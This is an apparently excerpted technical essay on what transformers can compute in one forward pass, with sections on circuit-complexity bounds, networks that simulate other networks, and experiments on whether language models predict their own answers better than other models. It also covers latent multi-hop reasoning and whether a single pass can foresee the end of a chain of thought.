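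Strong lower bounds on the size of threshold circuits are known only at very low depth. *Hardness Amplification and the Approximate Degree of Constant-Depth Circuits* (2013) describes a function that AND/OR circuits compute at depth four and polynomial size, but that requires size exponential in roughly n^(2/5) on two-level circuits in which a majority gate takes its inputs from weighted threshold gates. Depth-three majority circuits can compute every function in AC0, including this one, at a size only moderately above polynomial. *Computing Majority by Constant Depth Majority Circuits with Low Fan-in Gates* (2016) lists depth-two circuits whose top gate may also weight its inputs among the weakest for which nobody then knew a lower bound above polynomial size. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that strong bounds are still missing at depth three.

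The levels of TC0 might all coincide beyond some small depth. A shallow circuit could then replace any deeper one with a polynomial increase in size, and extra depth would only save gates. Until this is settled, nobody can prove in general that a deeper network can do things that no shallower, wider network can. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the fact that positions cannot read later text. They show that a comparable bound for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

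### Running a network and simulating a described one

When a network processes a quoted prompt, it applies its own weights directly, so it needs no description of them. A simulator, in the sense used in computability theory, takes a description of a network and an input for it, then computes what that network would do. It can handle many different networks, but it must use resources to read and follow the description.

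Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that does this for circuits. The prompt lists the gates of a threshold circuit, each with its type, its threshold and pointers to its inputs, followed by the bits on which to run it. Two transformer layers evaluate one level of gates:

1. In the first layer, each pointer finds the gate it belongs to and fetches the value of the gate or input it points to.
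2. In the second, each gate averages the values its pointers have fetched and compares the result with its threshold.

A transformer with 2d layers can therefore evaluate any circuit of depth d. (The proof also uses some layers at the start to read the input bits, which the figure of 2d includes only if the inputs count as a level of the circuit.)

A transformer cannot use this method to simulate itself. If addition takes depth 6, Merrill and Sabharwal's translation turns a 40-layer transformer into a circuit of depth 843, which takes 1,686 layers to evaluate. Even a one-layer transformer becomes a circuit of depth 24, which takes 48 layers, so a 40-layer transformer could not simulate it this way. These layer counts are for one construction, and a more efficient one might need far fewer.

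Circuit theorists have long studied how small such overheads can be. Cook and Hoover (1985), in *A Depth-Universal Circuit*, built a circuit of two-input gates that can simulate any circuit up to a given size and depth while being only a constant factor deeper. According to Bera, Fenner and colleagues (2008), in *Universal Quantum Circuits*, the target circuit must be specially encoded, and converting a standard description into that encoding takes depth of about log n · log log n. The construction also works only for depths of at least about log n. With two-input gates, the number of inputs that can affect an output at most doubles with each level, so a universal circuit needs about log n levels before an output can depend on every input.

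There is also a lower limit on size. Bera and colleagues give a counting argument that a universal circuit for all circuits with c two-input gates needs about c log n gates. There are so many target circuits that describing one takes about c log n bits, and each bit has to enter some gate. For large n, therefore, no universal circuit can simulate every circuit of its own size. Valiant's universal circuit comes close to this limit, with about c log c gates, but its depth grows in proportion to c.

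### Universal transformers

Transformers can avoid any overhead in depth by adding width. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, constructed a transformer with fixed internal weights that can imitate any transformer with the same number of layers and heads. Only its input embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, depends on the transformer being imitated. The embedding stores that transformer's weights in separate blocks of each token's vector, and each layer picks out the blocks it needs.

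If the target has L layers with one head each, the universal transformer's vectors have to be about L + 1 times as wide as the target's, or 41 times for 40 layers. With H heads per layer, where H is two or more, the embedding needs a block for every possible path through the heads, and the number of paths grows as H^L. For 40 layers with two heads each, the vectors would be more than a trillion times as wide. Liu and colleagues proved that any construction that reproduces the target's attention patterns needs a width of more than H^(L/2), which is about a million components in this example, even if the target's vectors have only one. Their transformers leave out the feed-forward networks that real models have. A transformer with random internal weights is also universal with probability 1 if it is wide enough.

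*On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that receives both the weights and the input as data, which is closer to reading a description. The simulator reproduces a single-layer transformer by carrying out its matrix operations one at a time. Each matrix multiplication takes three layers, and three multiplications must run in sequence, so imitating one layer of attention takes at least nine layers. This depth stays the same for longer inputs, but the network must get wider, because multiplying out the attention scores for n tokens takes on the order of n² heads. Dutta and colleagues conclude that a simulator of constant depth cannot imitate arbitrary encoders.

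Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, came much closer to practical sizes. They built an outer transformer that runs a smaller language model inside itself and also fine-tunes it, all in one pass. Earlier methods would have required trillions of parameters for this. The outer model has a few times as many parameters as the inner one if it only runs it, and eight to ten times as many if it also trains it:

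| Inner model (parameters) | Outer model, running only | Outer model, running and training |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M (0.125 billion) | 0.4 billion | 1.2 billion |
| OPT-350M (0.35 billion) | 1.2 billion | 3.4 billion |
| OPT-1.3B (1.3 billion) | 3.7 billion | 10.8 billion |
| OPT-2.7B (2.7 billion) | 7.4 billion | 21.8 billion |

The inner model's weights are supplied as extra vectors placed before the text, and attention multiplies them with the inner model's activations. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that the straightforward way to run the inner model would be to store its weights among the outer model's own and do an ordinary pass. They needed the inner model's weights as data because the outer model has to change them during the pass, and a network cannot change its own weights while it runs.

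Panigrahi and colleagues tested the construction on real text from WikiText-103. When it trained the inner model, GPT-2, on the first half of each passage, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the second half fell from 24.9 to 24.3. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 24.0. But they designed the outer model's weights by hand and changed some details of the architecture, so the result does not show that any trained language model contains such a simulator.

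### Does a network have its own weights as data?

These constructions let a network simulate others that are considerably smaller, shallower or narrower than itself. None of the simulators can simulate itself, and each uses at least as many layers as the network it simulates. Giving the 40-layer model a full description of its own weights would therefore not help it with the riddle. If running itself leaves too few layers to find the second letter, following a description of itself by any of these methods would leave no more.

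An ordinary pass does not give the network a description of its own weights. The weights multiply the vectors that pass through the network, but attention cannot read them. A prompt could not hold them either. A model with 27 billion 16-bit parameters has 432 billion bits of weights, while 131,072 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 2 million bits, about 200,000 times fewer.

A model could still have some information about its own weights if training had stored that information in them in a usable form. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a computer program can obtain its own complete text, but a program, unlike a network in one pass, has no fixed limit on its number of steps. Information about its weights might help a model with questions that running it cannot answer, such as how it would behave after further training. A model doesn't need this information to give the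 second letter of its next word, and how often models succeed at that has to be measured by experiment.

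## Do models predict their own short answers better than other models can?

A model that predicts its own answers correctly may only have learned what such answers usually look like, which another model could also learn. Binder and colleagues therefore trained two models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and compared how well each predicted the first model's answers. The second model's predictions, called cross-prediction, serve as the control. If the first model does better, it has privileged access, meaning an advantage in knowing its own behaviour that another model trained on the same examples lacks.

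Three of the four models in the study predicted their own short answers clearly better than other models could. Later experiments gave conflicting results about where this advantage comes from and how far it extends.

### The cross-prediction test

Binder and colleagues gave each model ordinary prompts and recorded its answers at temperature 0. The models completed sentences from Wikipedia, continued sequences of countries or colours, answered school science questions, and chose between options such as raising prices or sparing customers. The researchers then extracted a property of each answer, such as its second letter, its first word, whether it was an even number, or whether it favoured wealth.

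The researchers then trained the model further (fine-tuned it) on about 30,000 hypothetical questions of the form "Suppose you were asked the following", each paired with the correct property of the answer. They tested the models on six other sets of prompts, which covered the same properties but called for new kinds of answer. For example, a model that had practised second letters on Wikipedia sentences had to give the second letter of the next animal in a sequence. The models had to reply without a chain of thought.

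After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own answers rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Some of this rise may reflect more willingness to answer rather than more skill, because models without the training refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted refusals as errors. The comparison with other models avoids this problem because the fine-tuned models nearly always answered.

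| Target | Target's accuracy on itself | Outsider's accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable overall than Llama, but it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama did. Llama was also worse at predicting GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4o was, so general ability cannot explain the advantage in self-prediction. GPT-4 predicted itself better than another model could, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

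More examples did not bring GPT-4o up to Llama's accuracy at predicting Llama's answers. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000, slightly above its score in the main comparison but still 13 points below Llama's own.

They also tested whether models could predict how probable their answers were. On animal sequences, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples contained each model's most probable answer but no probabilities, so a model could hardly have learned the probabilities from the examples. But for Llama, the advantage of self-prediction training was clear only for first words and second letters, not for questions about ethical stance.

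The last experiment used the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself. Fine-tuning on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions, changed its behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. A model that had memorized facts about its own behaviour should have kept predicting the old answers.

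### Self-simulation and long answers

Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict their own answers through self-simulation. For example, a hypothetical question might quote "Near the summits of Mount" and ask for the second letter of the continuation. In their sketch, the network computes "Fuji" in a middle layer and extracts the "u" a few layers later. They present this as speculation because they measured only the models' replies and did not look inside the networks.

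The failures are consistent with a limit on how much sequential computation a model can do in one pass. Models did no better than guessing the most common response when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. GPT-4o failed to predict even the third word of its own answer. Writing a 200-token review ordinarily takes 200 passes in sequence, and a single pass can't fit that many steps.

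This fits a depth limit but doesn't prove one. The TC0 theorem doesn't apply, since 200 passes in a row still make a circuit of constant depth. A depth limit would have to come from the number of layers in the particular network, and there are other explanations. A model could probably work out the sentiment of its review from the facts about the film, without writing the review, so a failure there may mean that it never learned to do this. If nearly all its reviews are positive, always guessing "positive" is also very hard to beat. And small differences early in a story can change who the hero is, which makes the hero's name hard to predict by any method.

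A cleaner test would keep the property fixed and vary only its position, by asking for the first letter of the first, second, fifth and tenth words in texts that are equally predictable at each point. If depth is the obstacle, accuracy should fall as the number of passes rises, and the drop should come at later words in models with more layers.

Accurate self-prediction doesn't require self-simulation. Binder and colleagues asked Llama whether it would change its answer if a user replied "Are you sure?". After training, Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50 per cent. But GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time, so another model could learn Llama's tendency to change its answers equally well.

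### Do models simply predict similar models better?

If models generally predict similar models better, each model will be its own best predictor even without privileged access, because it resembles itself most. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this explanation on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of these models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

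The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences, such as "The keys are rusty" and "The keys is rusty". The prompted measure asks the model which sentence is better English, or whether each one is acceptable. They then checked how well model A's prompted answers matched model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If models have privileged access to their own preferences, the match should be closer when A and B are the same model than their similarity alone would predict.

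Song and colleagues found no evidence that a model predicts its own preferences better than a very similar model does. On the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models enough to be informative, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. More similar models matched better, but pairs of nearly identical models did not differ significantly from a model paired with itself. Once the researchers controlled for similarity, pairs of unrelated models scored 0.05 higher than self-pairs. A second experiment, on judging which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result for Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

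The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and models without fine-tuning also performed poorly in Binder and colleagues' study. Song and colleagues also asked different questions, such as "Which sentence is better English?" That question is about English, so a model can answer it correctly while assigning the other sentence a higher probability. With correlations this low, the prompted answers also contained little information about the model's own preferences, so any advantage in predicting itself would have been hard to detect.

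Still, Binder and colleagues never tested how well a nearly identical model could predict another's answers, so similarity could still explain their results. One result is slight evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 36.2 per cent when predicting GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company, barely above its 35.2 per cent on Llama. GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6 per cent accuracy.

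The similarity explanation is also compatible with self-simulation. Suppose a model predicts both itself and other models by computing its own answer and working out the property from it, and that this gives the right prediction about itself on 90 per cent of prompts. If a near-twin gives the same answers 95 per cent of the time, the model will be right about the twin in about 86 per cent of cases, a few points less than for itself. The method would mostly fail for a very different model. Self-simulation would therefore produce the pattern that Song and colleagues describe, in which accuracy rises smoothly with similarity. They dispute that a model has special knowledge of itself, but their objection does not settle whether the network runs its ordinary computation on the quoted prompt.

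*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar middle position, attributing the advantage to each model's access to its own learned abstractions rather than to explicit awareness of its own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can simulate itself just by computing an answer as usual, without representing that computation.

### Later comparisons

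Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, included a closely related model among those they compared with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models to describe what kind of text, such as names of cities, activates particular directions in Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors. The table gives two measures of the descriptions' quality, each out of 100.

| Model giving the description | Match with reference descriptions | Fit to new internal vectors |
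|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The older Llama of the same size did about as well as the target, while a much larger related model did worse. The similarity explanation predicts this result, although the task concerns internal vectors rather than answers.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reversed the comparison by using one predictor and two nearly identical targets. Qwen3-8B was trained to say how its answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. The correct replies in the training data came from the original model, but training slightly changed the model's behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for exam questions with hints, 82 per cent for moral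 judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. The model therefore predicted its current behaviour better than that of the earlier version that had supplied its training data, but only when the training also kept its ordinary behaviour close to where it started.

Two studies from August 2026 found less of an advantage. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, such as whether a model would still misread a piece of code after its variables were renamed. Each model learned to predict both itself and the other, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested how well models predict the likelihood that an edit will change an answer. Qwen could predict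 Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, but in a comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the models were better at predicting themselves.

These results don't directly contradict Binder and colleagues. To predict the effect of an edit by self-simulation, a network would have to work out its answers to two prompts and compare them, and the answers may be long. The models were also small. GPT-3.5 showed almost no advantage in the original study, and Binder and colleagues suspect it was too weak for the required reasoning. Models with 8 billion parameters may have the same problem, although Guo and colleagues got a positive result from one of them.

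Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) found in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that four GPT and Gemini models were no better at judging their own temperature setting than at judging other models' settings. Self-simulation could not have helped them, because software applies the temperature after the forward pass ends.

### How many steps fit into one pass?

If self-simulation works as Binder and colleagues suggest, a question about a model's own answer is a two-hop question. A hop is one step in a chain of facts, where each step needs the result of the one before. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops. Tests of how many hops a model can manage without writing anything down therefore give some idea of how much self-simulation it could do.

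For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt wrote questions for which guessing the most common answer is right less than 5 per cent of the time. The figures in brackets are for prompts without padding tokens. In the other runs for the two newer models, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question as padding.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
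| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% (17%) | 7% (5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% (46%) | 34% (18%) |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning and had to discourage it through the prompt, so there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

Padding adds no sequential steps, but it nearly doubled Gemini's score on three hops, so without padding the model cannot have been doing everything its depth allowed. The hop counts therefore measure what models have learned to do in one pass, which may be much less than their layers allow.

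Sequential steps seem to be the difficult part. Greenblatt also asked models to add two numerical facts, which they can look up in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro got 89 per cent of these sums right, but only 36 per cent when it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, which adds a sequential step. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 85.7 to 7.3 per cent.

How well a model chains facts without reasoning aloud depends on how many facts there are and on whether it recalls them or reads them in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, on two-hop questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" and on longer chains, using only chains for which the model knew every fact. Three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions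 from memory, and at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with decoys, the same models got at least 94 per cent right up to three hops, and Kimi got 58 per cent right at five. The figures from memory are more relevant to self-simulation, because a model's weights store both what it would say next and how the word is spelled.

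Too little training can make a model fail even when the prompt contains all the facts it needs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same year as each of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. No model reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing among the three years. When the prompt contained no background text, only the transformers reached about 50 per cent. The paper concludes that this ability emerges late in training.

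None of these tests varies the number of layers alone, so they can't show how much an extra layer would help. They suggest that the best of these models can do perhaps one or two steps beyond simple recall in a single forward pass. That would be enough to predict the second letter of an easy continuation. If the answer already takes two hops, predicting its second letter is in effect a three-hop question. The extra step might succeed a little over half the time, judging by Gemini's fall from 60 to 34 per cent.

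GPT-4's results show how rough such estimates are. It answered fewer than one in ten of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, yet it predicted itself with 49.6 per cent accuracy in Binder and colleagues' test. Some of the difference comes from properties with only two possible values, which are easy to guess. Practice probably helped too, since the models in that test had seen thousands of examples of the same few second steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models that could not combine two invented facts from fine-tuning, but could succeed when one was a natural fact. Spelling is like a natural fact in this respect, because a model knows it long before being trained to predict itself.

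### Looking for the two steps inside the network

Guo and colleagues came closest to testing self-simulation directly. They ran their trained model on pairs of prompts with different answers and copied internal vectors from one run into the other, one layer and token position at a time. They measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer and how far it shifted the model's prediction about itself. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across positions, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the constraint on its ordinary behaviour.

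Answering and self-prediction thus depend on largely the same internal vectors. But this doesn't show that the network computes the answer before the property, since it could compute both in parallel from the same information.

A direct test needs to establish the order. Binder and colleagues suggest studying an open-weight model such as Llama 70B, and the experiment could go like this:

1. Ask the model for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", and apply the final readout at every layer. "Fuji" should become recognizable before "u" does.
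2. In a middle layer, replace the part of the vector that encodes "Fuji" with the part that encodes "Kenya" from another run. The reply should change from "u" to "e". With "Rushmore" instead, it should stay "u".
3. Repeat the replacement in higher layers. Once the network has found the letter, changing the name should no longer have any effect.

The second step matters most, because finding "Fuji" inside the network doesn't show that the network uses it. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies of two-hop questions found that higher layers often don't use the intermediate answer, even when lower layers retrieve it correctly. If the model has instead learned to go directly from the prompt to the letter, swapping the names should not change the reply.

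A variation would test the depth limit. The model's answer to a riddle might settle at layer 38 of 40, and the model might get the answer's second letter wrong. The researchers could then copy the settled vector back into layer 20 and continue the pass from there, which gives the network 18 more layers to find the letter. If the model now gets it right, it already had the ability to find the letter but had too few layers left after the answer settled.

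## Can a model foresee in one pass where its own chain of thought will end?

A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs its layers 1,000 times in a row. If it has 40 layers, it can use up to 40,000 layers of computation to get from the prompt to the final answer G(x). To predict that answer in a single pass, it has to compute the same result with only 40 layers. Whether it can do so depends on what the extra passes contribute, which theorists have worked out for chains of thought of different lengths.

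### What each length of reasoning adds

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime so that each number is a single token. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can give the answers directly for every problem size. But a fixed-width transformer can write out the working for problems of any size, with five layers for arithmetic expressions and four for systems of equations. Each token the model writes becomes input to the bottom layer, so the effective depth grows in proportion to the length of the working.

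How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length T grows with the input length n. If T is constant, the model still cannot solve problems outside TC0, because a constant number of constant-depth circuits in a row still has constant depth. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that this remains true when software samples the tokens at random.

A chain whose length is proportional to log n doesn't get the model out of TC0 either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, point out that a circuit can test every possible chain at the same time. For each candidate, it checks that the model would write each token after the ones before it, and these checks can all run in parallel because the candidate is already complete. Only one candidate passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens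 and T = log2 n, there are about n^15.6 candidates, a polynomial number. In principle, then, a shallow circuit can always compute where a chain this short will end, although nobody could build this one for an input of a million tokens, where there are about 10^94 candidates.

The first real gain comes when T is proportional to n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can then imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The transformer writes one state per token, finding each by looking up the previous state and the next input symbol. An automaton can track the five shuffled cups using the 120 possible orders as its states, so a list of n moves takes about n tokens. A linear chain of thought can therefore solve this NC1-complete problem, which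 a single pass cannot solve unless TC0 equals NC1.

If T may be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers can solve every problem in P by having them imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, attention adds up all the past moves to calculate that position, then finds the last token that wrote a symbol there. Transformers cannot solve any problem outside P, because an ordinary computer can carry out polynomially many passes in polynomial time.

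Transformers can simulate every Turing machine if T is unlimited, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Turing's halting theorem shows that no program can always determine whether a given machine will stop. Therefore, for some models, no network of any depth can always predict whether the reasoning will end.

### If one pass could always give the final answer

These bounds have two consequences for a model that tries to foresee its own final answer. Both are derivations from the published theorems, not theorems that the papers themselves state. One depends on an unproved conjecture and goes as follows:

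1. Take any yes-or-no problem in P, such as whether an applicant is eligible under a long list of rules. Some transformer solves it with a chain of thought of polynomial length, so its final answer G(x) is correct for every x.
2. Suppose that some transformer with a fixed number of layers, either the same one or another, can always give G(x) in a single pass when someone quotes x and asks for the final answer.
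3. A single pass is a TC0 computation, and so is quoting x. The problem is therefore in TC0.
4. If this were possible for every such model, every problem in P would be in TC0.

So unless P equals TC0, there is a model whose final answers no single pass can always predict. One example is a model that works through the eligibility rules one deduction at a time, because that problem is complete for P. If TC0 differs from NC1, which is a stronger conjecture, a model that tracks the five cups is also an example, and its chain of thought is only as long as its list of moves.

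The other derivation needs no conjecture, but it works only for much longer reasoning.

1. Merrill and Sabharwal show that an ordinary computer can carry out one pass over n tokens in about n² steps, since each position has to look at every earlier one. (Arithmetic on log-precision numbers multiplies this by some power of log n.)
2. The time hierarchy theorem, a classical result from the 1960s, guarantees that some yes-or-no problem D takes at most about n³ steps but cannot be solved in n^2.5 steps.
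3. Some transformer solves D with a chain of thought of about n³ tokens, one for each step of a Turing machine.
4. If a single pass could always give this transformer's final answer, a computer could solve D in little more than n² steps by carrying out that pass. This contradicts the theorem.

The hierarchy theorem rests on a kind of self-reference. D takes the text of a program as input, runs the program on that same text for up to about n^2.5 steps, and gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within that limit can agree with D on every input, because the two differ when the input is the program's own text. If the text is too short for the argument to work, we can lengthen it with meaningless comments. A model told to pick the option it did not predict has no correct prediction to make, but D always has a correct answer because it has more time than the programs it contradicts.

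### What the two arguments assume

Both arguments assume that the model always outputs its most probable token, uses the same weights for inputs of every length, and has log precision relative to the combined length of the input and the reasoning. The model that does the reasoning also has three unusual features from Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. Its attention is split equally among the highest-scoring positions, each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself, and each layer can select part of a vector before normalizing it (rescaling it to a standard size). The transformer used to predict the answer doesn't need these features, because the upper bounds hold with or without them.

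The unconditional argument also assumes that the predicting network has a fixed width and that its prompt contains no padding tokens. If the prompt had n² padding tokens, a pass would take about n⁴ steps, and we would need a chain of thought of about n⁵ tokens to exceed that. If the amount of padding is any fixed power of n, there is still some longer chain of thought whose end the network cannot predict in one pass. To rule out every polynomial amount of padding, we again need the conjecture that P differs from TC0.

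The unconditional argument compares the total work in a single pass with the total work in the reasoning. It doesn't depend on depth, so it would apply equally to a very deep network that did no more than about n² steps of work. It also doesn't cover reasoning of ordinary length. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, n³ is a billion. If the model writes only a few thousand tokens, comparing total work does not rule out that one pass could do the same job, and we have to rely on the conjectures about depth.

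Each argument constructs one special model and shows that any single-pass predictor of that model gets some inputs wrong. There must be infinitely many such inputs, because otherwise we could correct the predictor with a finite table of exceptions, but they may be very rare. A typical model may therefore still be able to foresee its typical answers. For example, a model that always ends by recommending caution is easy to predict, however long it reasons. We need experiments to find out how often trained models have settled on an answer before they start writing.

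### Five cups: one easy property and one hard one

A model might be unable to foresee its final answer and still be able to foresee something about it. Suppose a model tracks five cups, which start in the order ABCDE, and writes down the new order after every move:

- Swap the first and third cups: CBADE.
- Move the last cup to the front: ECBAD.
- Swap the second and fourth cups: EABCD.

Unless TC0 equals NC1, no fixed number of layers can give the final order for every list.

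A narrower question is whether the final order is even or odd. An order is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce it from ABCDE, and odd otherwise. Half of the 120 orders are even. Each move is also even or odd, and the final order is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd moves. Swapping two cups is odd. Moving the last cup to the front is even, because it takes four swaps to get past the other four cups. The list above has two odd moves, so the final order is even. A single pass can label every move at the same time, count the odd ones and check whether the total is odd, all of which is in TC0. The model can therefore predict whether its answer will be even or odd without first computing the answer.

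*Ceiling of a Task* shows that on random lists, this is essentially all that a shallow circuit can find out. Knowing whether the order is even or odd leaves 60 candidates, so a circuit can guess correctly one time in 60 instead of one time in 120. No constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can do noticeably better once the lists are long enough. If all the moves are even, the circuit learns nothing useful from counting, and one in 60 is pure chance. (The proof assumes a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length.)

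This is a claim about typical inputs, which worst-case theorems usually cannot provide. It's possible here because any list of moves can be disguised as a random one. For the case where all moves are even, the proof goes like this:

1. Choose a random even rearrangement to insert after each move, and undo it just before the next move. Treat each group of "undo, move, rearrange" as a single new move.
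2. The new list is completely random, whatever the original list was. But the inserted rearrangements cancel out, except at the two ends, so anyone who knows those two can convert the answer to the new list into the answer to the original.
3. Make many disguised copies and run the circuit on all of them in parallel. If the circuit does even slightly better than chance on random lists, the pattern of its answers across the copies reveals the true order.

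A circuit that was slightly better than chance on random lists could thus be turned into one that is right on every list and still has constant depth. This would put an NC1-complete problem in TC0.

It follows that a shallow circuit can't predict which cup will be on the left better than chance, although it can find out whether the order is even or odd without working through the moves. Suppose it could predict the left cup slightly more often than one time in five. Knowing whether the order is even or odd would then leave 12 possible orders with that cup on the left. By picking one of the 12 at random, the circuit would get the whole order right slightly more than one time in 60, which is impossible under the same conjecture.

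Small changes to the task can remove the difficulty. With four cups instead of five, computing the final order is in TC0, because the rearrangements of four objects can be broken down into parts that a circuit can handle by counting. And if only three moves on a list change the order of the cups, a shallow circuit can pick out those three and combine them, however long the list is.

### When a property is harder than the output

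A property of an output can also be harder to compute than the output itself. Suppose a model is told to repeat a list of n moves, each of which rearranges five cups. A single pass is enough to determine all n output tokens, since each is a copy of a token in the prompt. But determining whether the moves it would list put the cups back in their original order is an NC1-complete problem, even though the answer depends only on the output.

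This can happen only with long outputs, since a property of a single token takes no more than a table lookup.

### What trained networks do with the cups

*Ceiling of a Task* also reports experiments on lists of even moves. Small four-layer transformers that learned to write the running order were right on every test list, the longest of which had 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written orders with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected by chance.

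Other networks learned to follow the moves without writing anything down. During training they received the correct running order at every position, which gave them plenty to learn from. Regardless of the list's length, networks with two layers could follow about the first 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of moves, so the limit grows faster than the number of layers, at least in networks trained only for this task.

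General-purpose models did much worse. The researchers described the same problem to Qwen3 models as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. When it wrote out its reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62 per cent of the time for four rotations and 29 per cent for eight. Without reasoning, no model scored above 3 per cent, even for four rotations. A lack of depth can hardly be the reason, since a two-layer network can learn to follow eight moves. The Qwen models did equally badly on two similar problems that are in TC0. They seem never to have learned to do this kind of task without writing out their reasoning.

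These experiments score the answers against the correct orientation, which isn't quite the same as testing self-prediction. When a model's reasoning leads to the wrong orientation, as Qwen's did for most lists of eight rotations, the model can predict its final answer correctly only by anticipating its own mistakes. A test of self-prediction would have to compare the model's immediate answer for each list with the final answer it reaches after reasoning.

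### Padding adds width

Padding tokens lengthen the text without adding the sequential steps that reasoning adds. Their content is fixed in advance, so the network processes all of them in the same pass. With n² padding tokens, the circuit for that pass has more gates but the same depth. The number of gates is still polynomial in n, so the computation stays in TC0.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that transformers with polynomially many padding tokens can solve every problem in TC0. The proof uses the same idealized form of attention as Merrill and Sabharwal's work on chain of thought. The extra tokens store intermediate results. Suppose we want to know whether any three people in a group of 100 all know one another. With 100³, or a million, padding tokens, each token can check one combination of three people, and the network then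 only has to determine whether any check succeeded.

In principle, padding could help a model foresee the end of a short chain of thought. If a model writes out ten yes-or-no decisions and then answers, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A network with enough padding could check all of them at once, as in the argument by Li and colleagues. It would need somewhat more layers than the model, because it has to set up the candidates, do the model's computation on each, and select the one that passes. But no polynomial amount of padding can make a fixed-depth transformer follow five cups through every list of moves, unless TC0 equals NC1.

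### Looping adds depth

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. If the number of repetitions is fixed, the transformer is a deeper network of fixed depth. It can solve a larger class of problems only if it repeats the block more times for longer inputs.

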